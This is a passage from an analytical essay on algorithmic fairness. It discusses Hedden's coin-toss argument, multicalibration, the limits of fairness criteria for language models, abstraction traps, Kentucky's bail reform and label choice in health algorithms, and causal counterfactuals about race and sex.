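If the criteria conflict, perhaps fairness does not require all of them. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that it requires at most one. He considers eleven criteria, including calibration within groups, both balance conditions, equal error rates, equal predictive values and statistical parity. By unfairness he means unfairness to individuals because of the group they belong to, and he applies the term to predictions, not to what people do with them. His argument has three premises:

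1. If a criterion is necessary for fairness, no perfectly fair algorithm can violate it.
2. A certain algorithm for predicting coin tosses is perfectly fair.
3. That algorithm violates every one of the eleven criteria except calibration within groups.

If the premises are true, the other ten criteria are not necessary for fairness.

In the example, everyone gets a coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The algorithm uses that number as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Room A happens to contain 12 people with coins marked 0.75 and 8 with coins marked 0.125. Room B contains 10 people with coins marked 0.6 and 10 with coins marked 0.4. If the coins land in exactly these proportions, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

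| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The algorithm makes fewer mistakes in room A because the coins there have probabilities of heads further from 0.5, which makes their flips easier to predict. It ignores which room a coin is in, and no other method could be expected to predict better. The base rates are equal, so these failures do not follow from the impossibility theorems.

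The first premise is close to a definition and the third is arithmetic, so the dispute is about the second premise and how much follows from it. To answer the objection that coins are too unlike people, Hedden replaces them with borrowers. He suggests taking any calibrated prediction of who will repay a loan and sorting the borrowers into two rooms at random. As with the coins, the error rates may differ between the rooms, even though nobody is disadvantaged because of the room they are in.

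A better objection is that a room is unlike the groups people worry about. Race affects where people live, how often the police stop them and which facts end up on a questionnaire. Someone could hold that equal error rates are necessary only between groups with such a history, and the coin example could not refute this, because the rooms have no history. Hedden acknowledges the difference. He claims only that the criteria are not general requirements, and allows that violating them can be evidence of unfairness.

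Others reject his conclusion more directly. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply in which she and three colleagues argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness criteria. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues for sometimes equalising error rates when base rates differ, even if doing so worsens calibration. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) question calibration, the criterion that Hedden does not reject. According to Raghavan's summary, they hold that whether fairness requires calibration depends on whether one group ends up worse off than another as a result.

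Calibration can also conflict with ignoring group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that those in room A land heads 10 per cent of the time and those in room B 30 per cent. A score must then use the room to be calibrated within each room. Hedden is inclined to keep calibration and let the score use group membership.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) had already made the point that error rates in real decisions depend on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on how a decision-maker treats its members. This problem is known as infra-marginality. Suppose a court detains everyone above a certain risk. In one group, 100 members would not reoffend if released, and the court detains 40 of them, so the false positive rate is 40 per cent. The police then begin arresting members of the group for trivial offences, which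 adds 100 low-risk people who would not reoffend and whom the court releases. The false positive rate falls to 20 per cent, although the court has not changed its rule and the police are treating the group worse.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that decision-makers should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply one cut-off to everybody. Accuracy may require using a protected characteristic. Women commit fewer violent crimes than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk, and Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women. Using different cut-offs to equalise error rates, by contrast, can mean detaining people in one group while releasing riskier people in another.

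The case for a single cut-off depends on accurate risk estimates. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that the estimates are often inaccurate, since Black and white people who commit the same minor offence may face different chances of arrest. They also allow exceptions for lending and education, where different standards for different groups may have long-run benefits.

Some evidence suggests that people's intuitions depend on similar considerations. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-detection systems for two racial groups. When models trained separately on each group were equally accurate, or when participants weren't told how accurate they were, participants preferred a final system with equal accuracy for both groups. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants often thought it fairer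 to preserve the difference. The survey is weak evidence about what defendants would accept, because the respondents came largely from university mailing lists, student dormitories and data-science groups, and they judged accuracy rather than false positives that might put someone in jail.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) defends the use of error rates while accepting much of this criticism. She argues that predictive parity is about what a judge should believe, whereas fairness is usually about what a judge should do. A slight suspicion may justify searching an airline passenger but not convicting a defendant. The difference comes from how a society weighs the two kinds of error. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, for example, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

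Hellman argues that a decision-maker should weigh false positives against false negatives in the same way for every group. She proposes, as an indicator, comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. In Broward County this ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

The ratio also differs in Hedden's example, where it is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. Hellman concedes that the ratio depends on the strength of the evidence about each group's members, so a difference does not prove that anyone weighed the errors unequally. She treats a difference as a reason to investigate when a group has suffered discrimination. The data may be wrong, or they may be accurate but using them may compound an earlier injustice. If Black children attended worse schools and left early, and a risk score counts that against them, the court punishes them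 again for how the schools treated them. Hedden's example gives no reason to suspect either problem, because the coins are assigned at random.

This is a convincing defence of error rates as a warning sign, and Hedden's argument is compatible with it. Hellman's separation of belief from action is less convincing, because judges act on what they believe. If the same score meant a lower risk for Black defendants than for white ones, a judge who used a single cut-off would detain Black defendants on weaker grounds. Hellman accepts that unequal accuracy can be unfair, depending on whom the errors favour.

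### Calibration in many overlapping groups

Calibration within a few large groups is easy to abuse. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighbourhood. Suppose 20 per cent of applicants from a mostly Black neighbourhood would default. Half the applicants have clean credit records and a default rate of 5 per cent, and the other half have a rate of 35 per cent. A bank that ignores credit records can give everyone a score of 20 per cent. If default rates in the neighbourhood do not differ by race, this score is calibrated for every race, yet the bank can use it to turn away the creditworthy applicants.

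Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, makes this harder. The designer fixes a large collection of groups, which may overlap. It could include every group that a short rule about race, sex, age, income and credit record can pick out. For every group g in the collection and every score s, the outcome rate must be within a small margin α of the score:

|P(Y = 1 | S = s, g) − s| ≤ α

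Practical versions exempt combinations of group and score that contain too few people to measure. The bank's score violates the condition if the collection includes people with clean credit records, because their score is 20 but their default rate is 5 per cent.

An algorithm can reach multicalibration by repeated correction. It starts with any score and searches for a group whose members with a given score have the outcome more or less often than the score implies, by at least a margin α. It moves those people's scores to the true rate and searches again. Each correction lowers the mean squared error by at least α² times the share of the population it affects. The error starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below zero, so the process has to stop. With a margin of 10 percentage points and corrections that each affect at least 1 per cent of people, it takes at most 10,000 steps. Unlike the method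 of Pleiss and colleagues, it makes predictions more accurate.

The collection of groups needs limits. If it included the group of all people who will default, every member of that group would need a score of nearly 1, and only a nearly perfect predictor could comply. Designers therefore restrict it to groups that are large enough to measure and that they can identify from the available features. Someone has to choose those features, and the guarantee does not cover a group that no rule in the collection can describe.

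Multicalibration also leaves the original conflict in place for any two groups in the collection with different base rates. For people who agree with ProPublica that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves, the only benefit is that better prediction reduces errors. The method does not correct the outcome data either. If the police record one group's offences more often, a multicalibrated score will reproduce the recorded rates in thousands of subgroups.

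### General-purpose language models

Researchers designed all of these criteria for a system with one task. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text in response to almost any request, and there is often no outcome to check its answer against. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that developers cannot make such a model fair by the existing technical definitions. They take the definitions one at a time and contend that each either does not extend to general-purpose models or is unworkable for them. Despite its title, the paper does not prove a theorem.

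Developers cannot delete national origin from a language model's training text the way a lender can delete the column for sex from a spreadsheet. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Alice had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. The sentence no longer makes sense if Portugal is removed. Models can also predict a writer's age, location and gender from ordinary Reddit posts.

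Group criteria face a different difficulty, because one model may serve many populations in settings with different base rates and different groups at risk, and equal error rates in one setting do not carry over to another. A system can also be unfair even when each of its parts is fair. Suppose an employer uses one model to screen CVs and another to screen writing samples, and each passes half the men and half the women. If the same men pass both screens, but the women's two results are unrelated, half the men and only a quarter of the women get through.

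Researchers often test language models by changing a detail in a prompt, such as the user's stated gender or dialect, and comparing the answers. Anthis and colleagues consider such tests informative but much weaker than the formal definitions. Counterfactual fairness, for instance, covers everything in a person's life that depends on group membership, much more than the wording of a prompt.

The argument is strong against certifying a language model as fair in general, but weaker against assessing one use of a model. When an employer has a model rank job applicants and later records how those it hired performed, there are predictions, outcomes and groups to compare, so the older criteria and theorems apply again. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend evaluations tied to particular contexts, along with standards for developer responsibility and methods that involve the people affected.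 Each evaluation needs someone who knows the setting well enough to say which groups are at risk and what would count as harm to them.

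## The argument that fairness is not a property of an algorithm

Selbst and colleagues argued in 2019 that fairness research had left knowledge of the setting out of its models. Two of the five, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had helped to write one of the mathematical definitions that the paper criticises. Their target was a habit that computer science students learn in their first week: abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them, and ignoring the rest. The argument runs roughly as follows:

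1. Fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice.
2. The technical definitions of fairness describe only a model with its inputs and outputs, which is one component of such a system.
3. A property of a whole system does not apply to a component considered apart from the rest.
4. So it is an error to call the component fair apart from its social setting.

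Selbst and colleagues call this "a category error, or as we posit here, an abstraction error". A category error applies a term to the wrong kind of thing, such as asking what a number weighs. They state premises 1 and 2 outright but leave premise 3, the weakest, mostly implicit.

### Five abstraction traps

An abstraction trap is an error that results when a technical model leaves out the social facts its goal depends on. Selbst and colleagues describe five such traps and suggest that designers first ask whether to build anything at all.

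Designers who skip that question fall into the solutionism trap, the failure to recognise that the best solution may not involve technology. A county that wants fewer people in jail before trial can commission a risk score. It can also adopt a presumption of release for everyone charged with a non-violent crime, which may make a score unnecessary. A team that starts from the software never compares these options. The remedy is to study the setting first, compare the tool with existing practice and other policies, and be willing to abandon it.

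The ripple effect trap is the failure to understand how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. The COMPAS questionnaire includes a question about how many of a defendant's friends have been arrested. Defendants who guess its purpose have a reason to lie, and lying will make the score wrong, since it is calculated as if answers were honest. Values can change too. A risk score used at sentencing quantifies dangerousness but not rehabilitation or retribution, so judges may come to give dangerousness more weight. Selbst and colleagues recommend pilot studies and "what if" exercises, such as asking what would happen if a newly elected government used a tool meant for releasing people to keep them in jail.

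Fairness can depend on procedure and context, and people can reasonably dispute what it means. Designers who expect a formula to settle all this fall into the formalism trap. For example, a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats a hiring test as suspect if it selects one group at less than 80 per cent of the rate of another. Friedler, Venkatasubramanian and three co-authors turned this threshold into a formal measure of discrimination. But in court, the threshold is only the first step. The employer can reply that the test is job-related and necessary, and the plaintiff can then show that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminates less. The formal measure leaves out both later steps. One remedy, drawn from the sociology of technology, is for designers to ask whose problem a definition solves and to keep it open to revision until they have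 heard from more of the people it affects. A court could also give defence lawyers a formal way to contest a score.

The portability trap is reusing a tool in a setting with different needs. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had developed for West Africa. The equipment failed, partly because the engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or pay for electricity. Software is even easier to move between settings. An employer screening CVs can tolerate false positives because interviews follow, but a false positive in court may keep someone in jail. A fairness constraint written for the employer could therefore protect against the wrong error in court. Selbst and colleagues want developers to describe the uses they had in mind and to assume that even software labelled "fair" may need changes in a new setting.

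Finally, the framing trap is the failure to model the entire system over which fairness is supposed to hold. The vendor of a risk-scoring tool might guarantee that, with certain cut-offs, racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage. The guarantee assumes that judges do what the tool recommends. If they follow it only some of the time, or depart from it more often for one group, the guarantee may not hold. The remedy is to model at least one social element, such as the judge's decision, along with a technical one, such as the score.

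### Kentucky's bail reform

Kentucky changed how judges used a risk score without changing the score. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), from March 2011 the state scored defendants from 0 to 24 on 12 yes-or-no questions. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and an earlier felony conviction added 1. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Judges heard the risk level but not the number.

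From June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges set no money bail (the sum a defendant must post to leave jail before trial) for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. About 90 per cent of cases were scored low or moderate risk. Before the law, judges had set no money bail in only 32 per cent of those cases.

A 2018 study by Megan Stevenson found that the reform benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban counties. Within a single county, releases rose by similar amounts for both races. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) cites this result as evidence that a score's effects depend heavily on the officials who use it.

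Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, examined the same law using about 142,000 cases. Before it took effect, Black and white defendants rated low or moderate risk avoided money bail at similar rates. The law's recommendation raised that rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. White defendants then avoided money bail more often than Black defendants with identical scores. Among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, there was no consistent racial gap before or after.

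When Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded to the law, the racial gap shrank by three-quarters, and the remainder could not be distinguished from chance. Most of the gap therefore came from differences between judges, although the data do not rule out some unequal treatment by individual judges. Albright suspects that the recommendation gave elected judges less political cover in racially mixed places. The evidence for this is thin, because the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants loses statistical significance once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural.

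A racial gap can appear across a state even when every judge treats both races alike. In a simplified example, everyone has the same low score.

| | Rural county | Urban county | All white defendants | All Black defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 800 white, 20 Black | 200 white, 80 Black | 1,000 | 100 |
| No money bail before the law | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| No money bail after the law | 50% | 35% | 47% | 38% |

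Calibration, predictive parity and error rate balance depend only on scores or labels, groups and outcomes, not on what the judge decides. Since the law left the questions and the points alone, the same defendants would have had the same scores with or without it, and no statistic of those scores could reveal that some judges had become more lenient than others. (More releases can alter the recorded outcomes, because a person in jail cannot miss a court date. But that would not show which judges had followed the recommendation.)

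The judges' behaviour also accounted for more of the gap than the score did. If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points. The law's effect also did not come mainly from giving judges new information, since a revised version of the paper (Albright, 2025) estimates that they had already used the risk levels in about 80 per cent of cases before the law.

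In 2011 Kentucky changed the advice that accompanied its own risk score, which changed what happened to defendants. In 2013 it replaced the score with the Public Safety Assessment, a tool developed by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. The Intercept (2020) reported that this switch had no effect on racial disparities or on how many people the state released. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who examined reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, concluded that the effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

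### Would COMPAS be just without a racial disparity?

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning and describes the experience as an exercise in disillusionment. He argues that an algorithm's statistics are only weakly related to harm and justice, and that asking whether those statistics are fair is "effectively a category error". His position is stronger than that of Selbst and colleagues, who thought that designers might still make useful claims about fairness if they modelled enough of the setting.

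Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in it. There would still be reasons to doubt it. Detaining people because of their predicted risk means jailing them for something they have not done. Defendants may be unable to understand or challenge their scores. Jailing someone also affects other people, most heavily in communities where many people are already in jail. Narayanan argues that equal error rates would not resolve any of these objections, though he does not insist that the objections are correct.

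He also cites a survey by Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. They concluded from the answers that even a short detention does such grave harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. They wrote that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. If they are right, a version of COMPAS with equal error rates across races would still help courts wrongly detain people of every race.

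Hiring software is another of Narayanan's examples. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists who tested Retorio, which analyses videos of applicants, found that the same video scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the applicant's face.

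A useless tool can in fact do well on several fairness criteria. Suppose a program ignores the applications and selects 30 per cent of people at random. On average it selects 30 per cent of every group, with a false positive rate of 30 per cent and a false negative rate of 70 per cent in each. It therefore satisfies statistical parity and error rate balance while telling the employer nothing. (Predictive parity would fail if the groups had different shares of good workers.)

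These examples are convincing evidence that equality between groups is not enough for justice, but they do not show that an algorithm is the wrong kind of thing to be fair. If a court convicted innocent people of every race at the same rate, it would not follow that courts cannot be fair or unfair. Narayanan's point about justice is separate from the claim of a category error, and would hold even if that claim were wrong.

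### Objections and replies

Premise 3 claims that a property of the whole does not apply to a component by itself. One objection is that a component can still have defects that show up when it is tested alone. The safety of a journey depends on the driver, the road and the speed limit, yet an engineer can test a brake on a bench and find it defective. A risk score can have such defects too, such as poor calibration within groups. Even in Kentucky the score mattered, since it would have produced a 3.3-point gap if every judge had followed the recommendation.

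Critics can answer that engineers test brakes separately only because they already know what a car needs from them. A good bicycle brake would be lethal on a lorry. This reply supports a weaker version of premise 3, that nobody can tell which properties of a component matter without knowing about the whole, but not the stronger version, that no property of a component matters. The conclusion must therefore be weaker too. A developer may say that a score is calibrated for defendants in a particular county, but should not advertise it as fair. The word matters to Selbst and colleagues because labelling software "fair" encourages other people to use it where its assumptions do not hold.

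Hedden would reject premise 1, since he calls predictions "fair" and "unfair". But his coin-tossing algorithm from the previous section is fair only because of what he stipulates about its surroundings: the coins are marked accurately, and people get their coins and rooms at random. If someone had deliberately mismarked the coins in room B, the same algorithm would treat the people there unfairly. Even calibration is a relation between a score and a population, not a property of the score alone. So Hedden's example weakens the argument less than it first appears to.

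Premise 2, that the technical definitions cover only the model, is true of most of the research that Selbst and colleagues criticised, but the mathematics applies equally to judges' decisions. Albright measured such decisions, comparing how often Black and white defendants with the same score avoided money bail. Kentucky therefore illustrates a failure to measure the right thing, and the remedy was better measurement. Selbst and colleagues would welcome this, since it is their own remedy for the framing trap. They would add that counting outcomes still leaves out procedure. An employer who fires a worker because of her race breaks the law, while one who fires her for another reason may not, although the outcome is the same. This does limit what statistics can settle in a single case, but a pattern across hundreds of firings is often good evidence of the reason.

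Another problem is deciding where the system ends. If a fair score requires a fair court, a fair court may require fair policing, and fair policing may depend on schools and housing. On this reading of premise 1, only an entire society could be fair or unfair, which would not help a county choose a bail policy. Selbst and colleagues admit that designing for every social contingency is impossible. They advise designers to include at least one social element and to state which parts of the system a claim of fairness covers. The advice is sensible, but it means their own claims about fairness will also concern only part of a larger system. Their disagreement with earlier research is therefore largely about where to draw the boundary.

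Another response is to accept the argument but still use metrics to find problems. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) treats formal definitions of fairness as "diagnostics first and foremost". Its co-authors include Kleinberg and Raghavan, who helped to prove the impossibility theorem for scores. On this view, a metric can reveal a problem without certifying that a system is fair. Bias in facial analysis, for example, could be found and acted on without a definition of a fair system. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial systems performed worse on women and on people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM then reported improvements, and further research and advocacy led some governments to restrict facial recognition.

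Fairness metrics can indicate unfairness where there is none, or miss it where it exists. In Hedden's coin example, they indicate unfairness although nobody is treated unfairly. In Kentucky, an audit of the score would have missed most of the gap. Abebe and colleagues also warn that a measure meant to diagnose a problem can become a target. Some employers now treat the 80 per cent guideline as a goal in itself and overlook other kinds of discrimination. Diagnosing a problem also does not solve it. The scale of mass incarceration in the United States is well known, but there is too little will or agreement to end it.

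Narayanan, a committed critic of the metrics, accepts this diagnostic role for them but rejects treating them as constraints that a system must satisfy. His position would rule out methods such as randomly replacing scores, which Pleiss and colleagues studied. This disagreement is about policy, and the category argument does not settle it. A constraint might still do some good in a particular court or company, but finding out requires evidence.

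Abebe and colleagues also offer a partial answer to the formalism trap. Selbst and colleagues worry that writing a definition into code takes sides in a political dispute without an open process. But a vague standard, such as hiring the "most qualified applicant", also takes sides, because it leaves the choice to individual officials whose reasons may be hard to examine. A formal rule makes the choice explicit. Kentucky's legislature had to state which risk levels should go without money bail, and voters could read its answer and object to it. Researchers are still guessing why some judges departed from the recommendation more than others. This advantage of formal rules disappears when the rule is secret, as Northpointe's calculation of COMPAS scores was.

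## What the formulas take as given: labels, measurements and groups

Every fairness formula uses a table that someone has already filled in, with a row for each person and columns for an outcome, the features used to predict it, and the person's group. An analyst can calculate error rates or calibration from these columns whether or not they are accurate. If a court wants to know about crimes but the outcome column records arrests, the analyst can't detect the mismatch from these calculations.

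### Constructs and their measurements

Social scientists use the word construct for something they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence, a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of committing another crime. They infer it from observable data using a measurement model, which is a set of assumptions about how the two are related. The simplest model of socioeconomic status sets it equal to income, which puts a wealthy artist with low earnings near the bottom. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought this vocabulary to fairness research in *Measurement and Fairness*. They argue that many of the harms the field studies come from mismatches between a construct and its measurement, and that computer scientists miss these mismatches because they treat the measurement as the construct itself.

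Construct reliability is the degree to which similar inputs give similar measurements, including at different times. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 under one statistical model one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. Features can be unreliable too. The software behind Universal Credit, a British benefit, measured a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received in a one-month window that began with the claim. Someone who earned £1,000 a month, paid on 30 March and 29 April, could appear to earn £2,000 and lose benefits. The developers could have found the fault by checking whether the result depended on the start date.

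Construct validity is the degree to which a measured quantity captures the concept it stands for. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects.

| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? | COMPAS scores probably do, since Northpointe drew on theories of crime |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrests include false arrests and omit undetected crimes |
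| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures of the same construct? | A model gave a low score to a teacher whose principal, colleagues and pupils' parents praised her |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up some other construct? | A measure of socioeconomic status that matched gender perfectly would be suspect |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that went into neither the measure nor its design? | Height should help to predict weight |
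| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded hypotheses about the construct? | People with low socioeconomic status should tend to have worse health |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Teachers judged by test scores "teach to the test" |

### Arrests as a measure of crime

Northpointe's documentation for COMPAS defines recidivism as a new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years. How much this definition misrepresents reoffending depends on how evenly the police catch reoffenders. Suppose that two groups of 1,000 people each reoffend at the same rate, but the police patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily and catch more of its reoffenders. In both groups, a tool labels half the reoffenders and a fifth of everyone else as high risk. For simplicity, there are no false arrests, and the label does not affect whom the police catch.

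| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 400 | 400 |
| Of these, people the police arrest | 300 | 200 |
| People labelled high risk | 320 | 320 |
| Share of these who reoffend | 63% | 63% |
| Share of these with a new arrest | 47% | 31% |
| False positive rate, counting crimes | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate, counting arrests | 24% | 28% |

The tool satisfies predictive parity and error rate balance when outcomes are measured by crimes committed, but violates both when they are measured by arrests. In the arrest data, it appears too harsh on the lightly policed group. A vendor who trusted that data might then lower the cut-off for the heavily policed group until the predictive values matched. More people in that group who would never reoffend would be labelled high-risk, while the tool would look fairer in the arrest data.

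ProPublica and Northpointe both relied on new arrests, so this problem affects both sides' figures. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, conclude that without an unbiased record of who committed crimes, nobody can measure the fairness of COMPAS at all. That is a little too strong, because the figures do show how the labels relate to arrests. But they can't show how much of the difference in base rates is due to offending and how much to policing. Comparing COMPAS with similar tools won't help either, because, as Jacobs and Wallach point out, its scores would probably agree with those of any other tool based on arrests, which could make both look valid.

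### Health costs and health needs

Hospital records are better than court records for checking whether a label measures what it is supposed to measure. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, scores and outcomes of a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year in the United States.

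The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically for the care programme, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctors, who considered them for it. The algorithm did not use race, yet at the 97th percentile Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Tests of blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

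The reason was the label the manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict, which was the cost of a patient's care in the following year. The manufacturer assumed that expensive patients are the ones who need help. As a forecast of cost, the score was well calibrated by race. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 per cent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care cost $1,801 a year less for Black patients than for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including difficulty in getting to a clinic, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them.

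A simplified example shows how a score can predict cost accurately but misjudge need. Suppose that each chronic illness leads to $1,000 of spending for a white patient and $800 for a Black patient. A predicted cost of $4,000 is then correct for a white patient with four illnesses and for a Black patient with five. Even a perfect forecast of cost would rank these two patients equally. Perfect prediction is one of the exceptions to the impossibility theorems, so a perfect forecast of which patients will have high costs could satisfy every criterion in the COMPAS dispute while sicker patients missed out on care.

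To measure the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues first simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used illnesses recorded during the year the algorithm was meant to predict, so it measures the size of the gap and does not forecast what another algorithm could achieve.

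They then trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the label.

| What the algorithm predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

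Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. Doctors' judgement had much less effect. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores, and chance could explain the difference.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. When the study appeared, the manufacturer and the researchers were planning to build such improvements into later versions.

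Choosing cost made some sense, because the care programme exists partly to save money and the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind were all judged on how well they predicted cost. Illness is also an imperfect label. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions, and the sickest patients are not necessarily the ones whom extra nursing would help most. Still, the evidence against cost is strong, because the laboratory results showed the same pattern as the count of illnesses.

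Problem formulation is the work of turning a vague aim, such as helping the patients who need it most, into a variable that software can predict. For *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) spent six months observing a corporate data science team do this work. They concluded that whether a project seems fair often depends as much on the formulation as on any property of the finished model. The hospital experiment supports this conclusion, since only the target changed, not the inputs or training method.

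Choosing features involves similar judgements, because many useful features correlate with race and someone has to decide which are unacceptable stand-ins for it. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, argues that this is a political and moral question with no purely technical answer, and that developers now make decisions about it that judges used to make.

### Changing race or sex in a causal model

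Counterfactual fairness compares a person's prediction with the one they would have received as a member of another group, so it requires that a modeller be able to change group membership. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that race and sex cannot be changed in this way.

Their main example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university accepted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants, largely because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Within departments, the gap disappeared. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, represents the case with two equations. Department choice depends on sex, D = f(S), and admission depends on both, A = g(S, D). The direct effect of sex is the change in A when S changes and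 D does not, and Pearl treats this effect as the discrimination.

The calculation assumes modularity, which means that a modeller can change one causal mechanism while the others stay as they were. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection has four steps:

1. A causal arrow connects two things that are distinct from each other.
2. Some supposed effects of sex, such as who applies to study mathematics, are part of what being a man or a woman means in a particular society.
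3. Changing those "effects" therefore changes the category of sex itself.
4. A model that holds the category constant while changing them does not describe sex as it exists in that society.

They compare sex to Catholicism. Attending Mass on Sunday is one of the practices that make the religion what it is, not an effect of being Catholic. One Catholic can stop going to Mass and remain Catholic, but if all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing.

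The second step is the most open to dispute, and they defend it with an example about earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind. Rejecting women is a different kind of wrong, because people treat women differently from men in many other parts of life. A model that reduces sex to a bodily trait with separate effects leaves out the reason for worrying about sex discrimination.

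Defenders of causal models often reply that an intervention need not be physically possible. According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), Pearl and Kusner hold that people can reason about a change of race or gender even though nobody can carry it out. This is a good answer to the statisticians' slogan "no causation without manipulation", but it doesn't address Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection. They accept imaginary interventions in general. They worry that changing race or gender produces a different kind of thing, just as removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves a hydroxide ion and not a different sort of water.

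*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) contains a more practical defence. It is often reasonable to infer that race made the difference when relevantly similar people of different races get different outcomes. A modeller who gives up modularity also can no longer separate an intervention from its effects. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) instead uses backtracking counterfactuals, which do not assume modularity. The analyst asks what background circumstances would have had to differ, rather than altering someone's race in the model.

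Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument weakens some causal methods more than others. If researchers send employers identical CVs under different names and one set gets fewer replies, the employers responded to the names, whatever race consists of, though explaining why that response is wrong may require an account of what race means to employers. Counterfactual fairness is more vulnerable because the modeller has to write separate equations for how group membership shaped a person's schooling, work and criminal record. If some of these partly make up the group, the equations wrongly treat them as its effects.

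### How fairness researchers classify race

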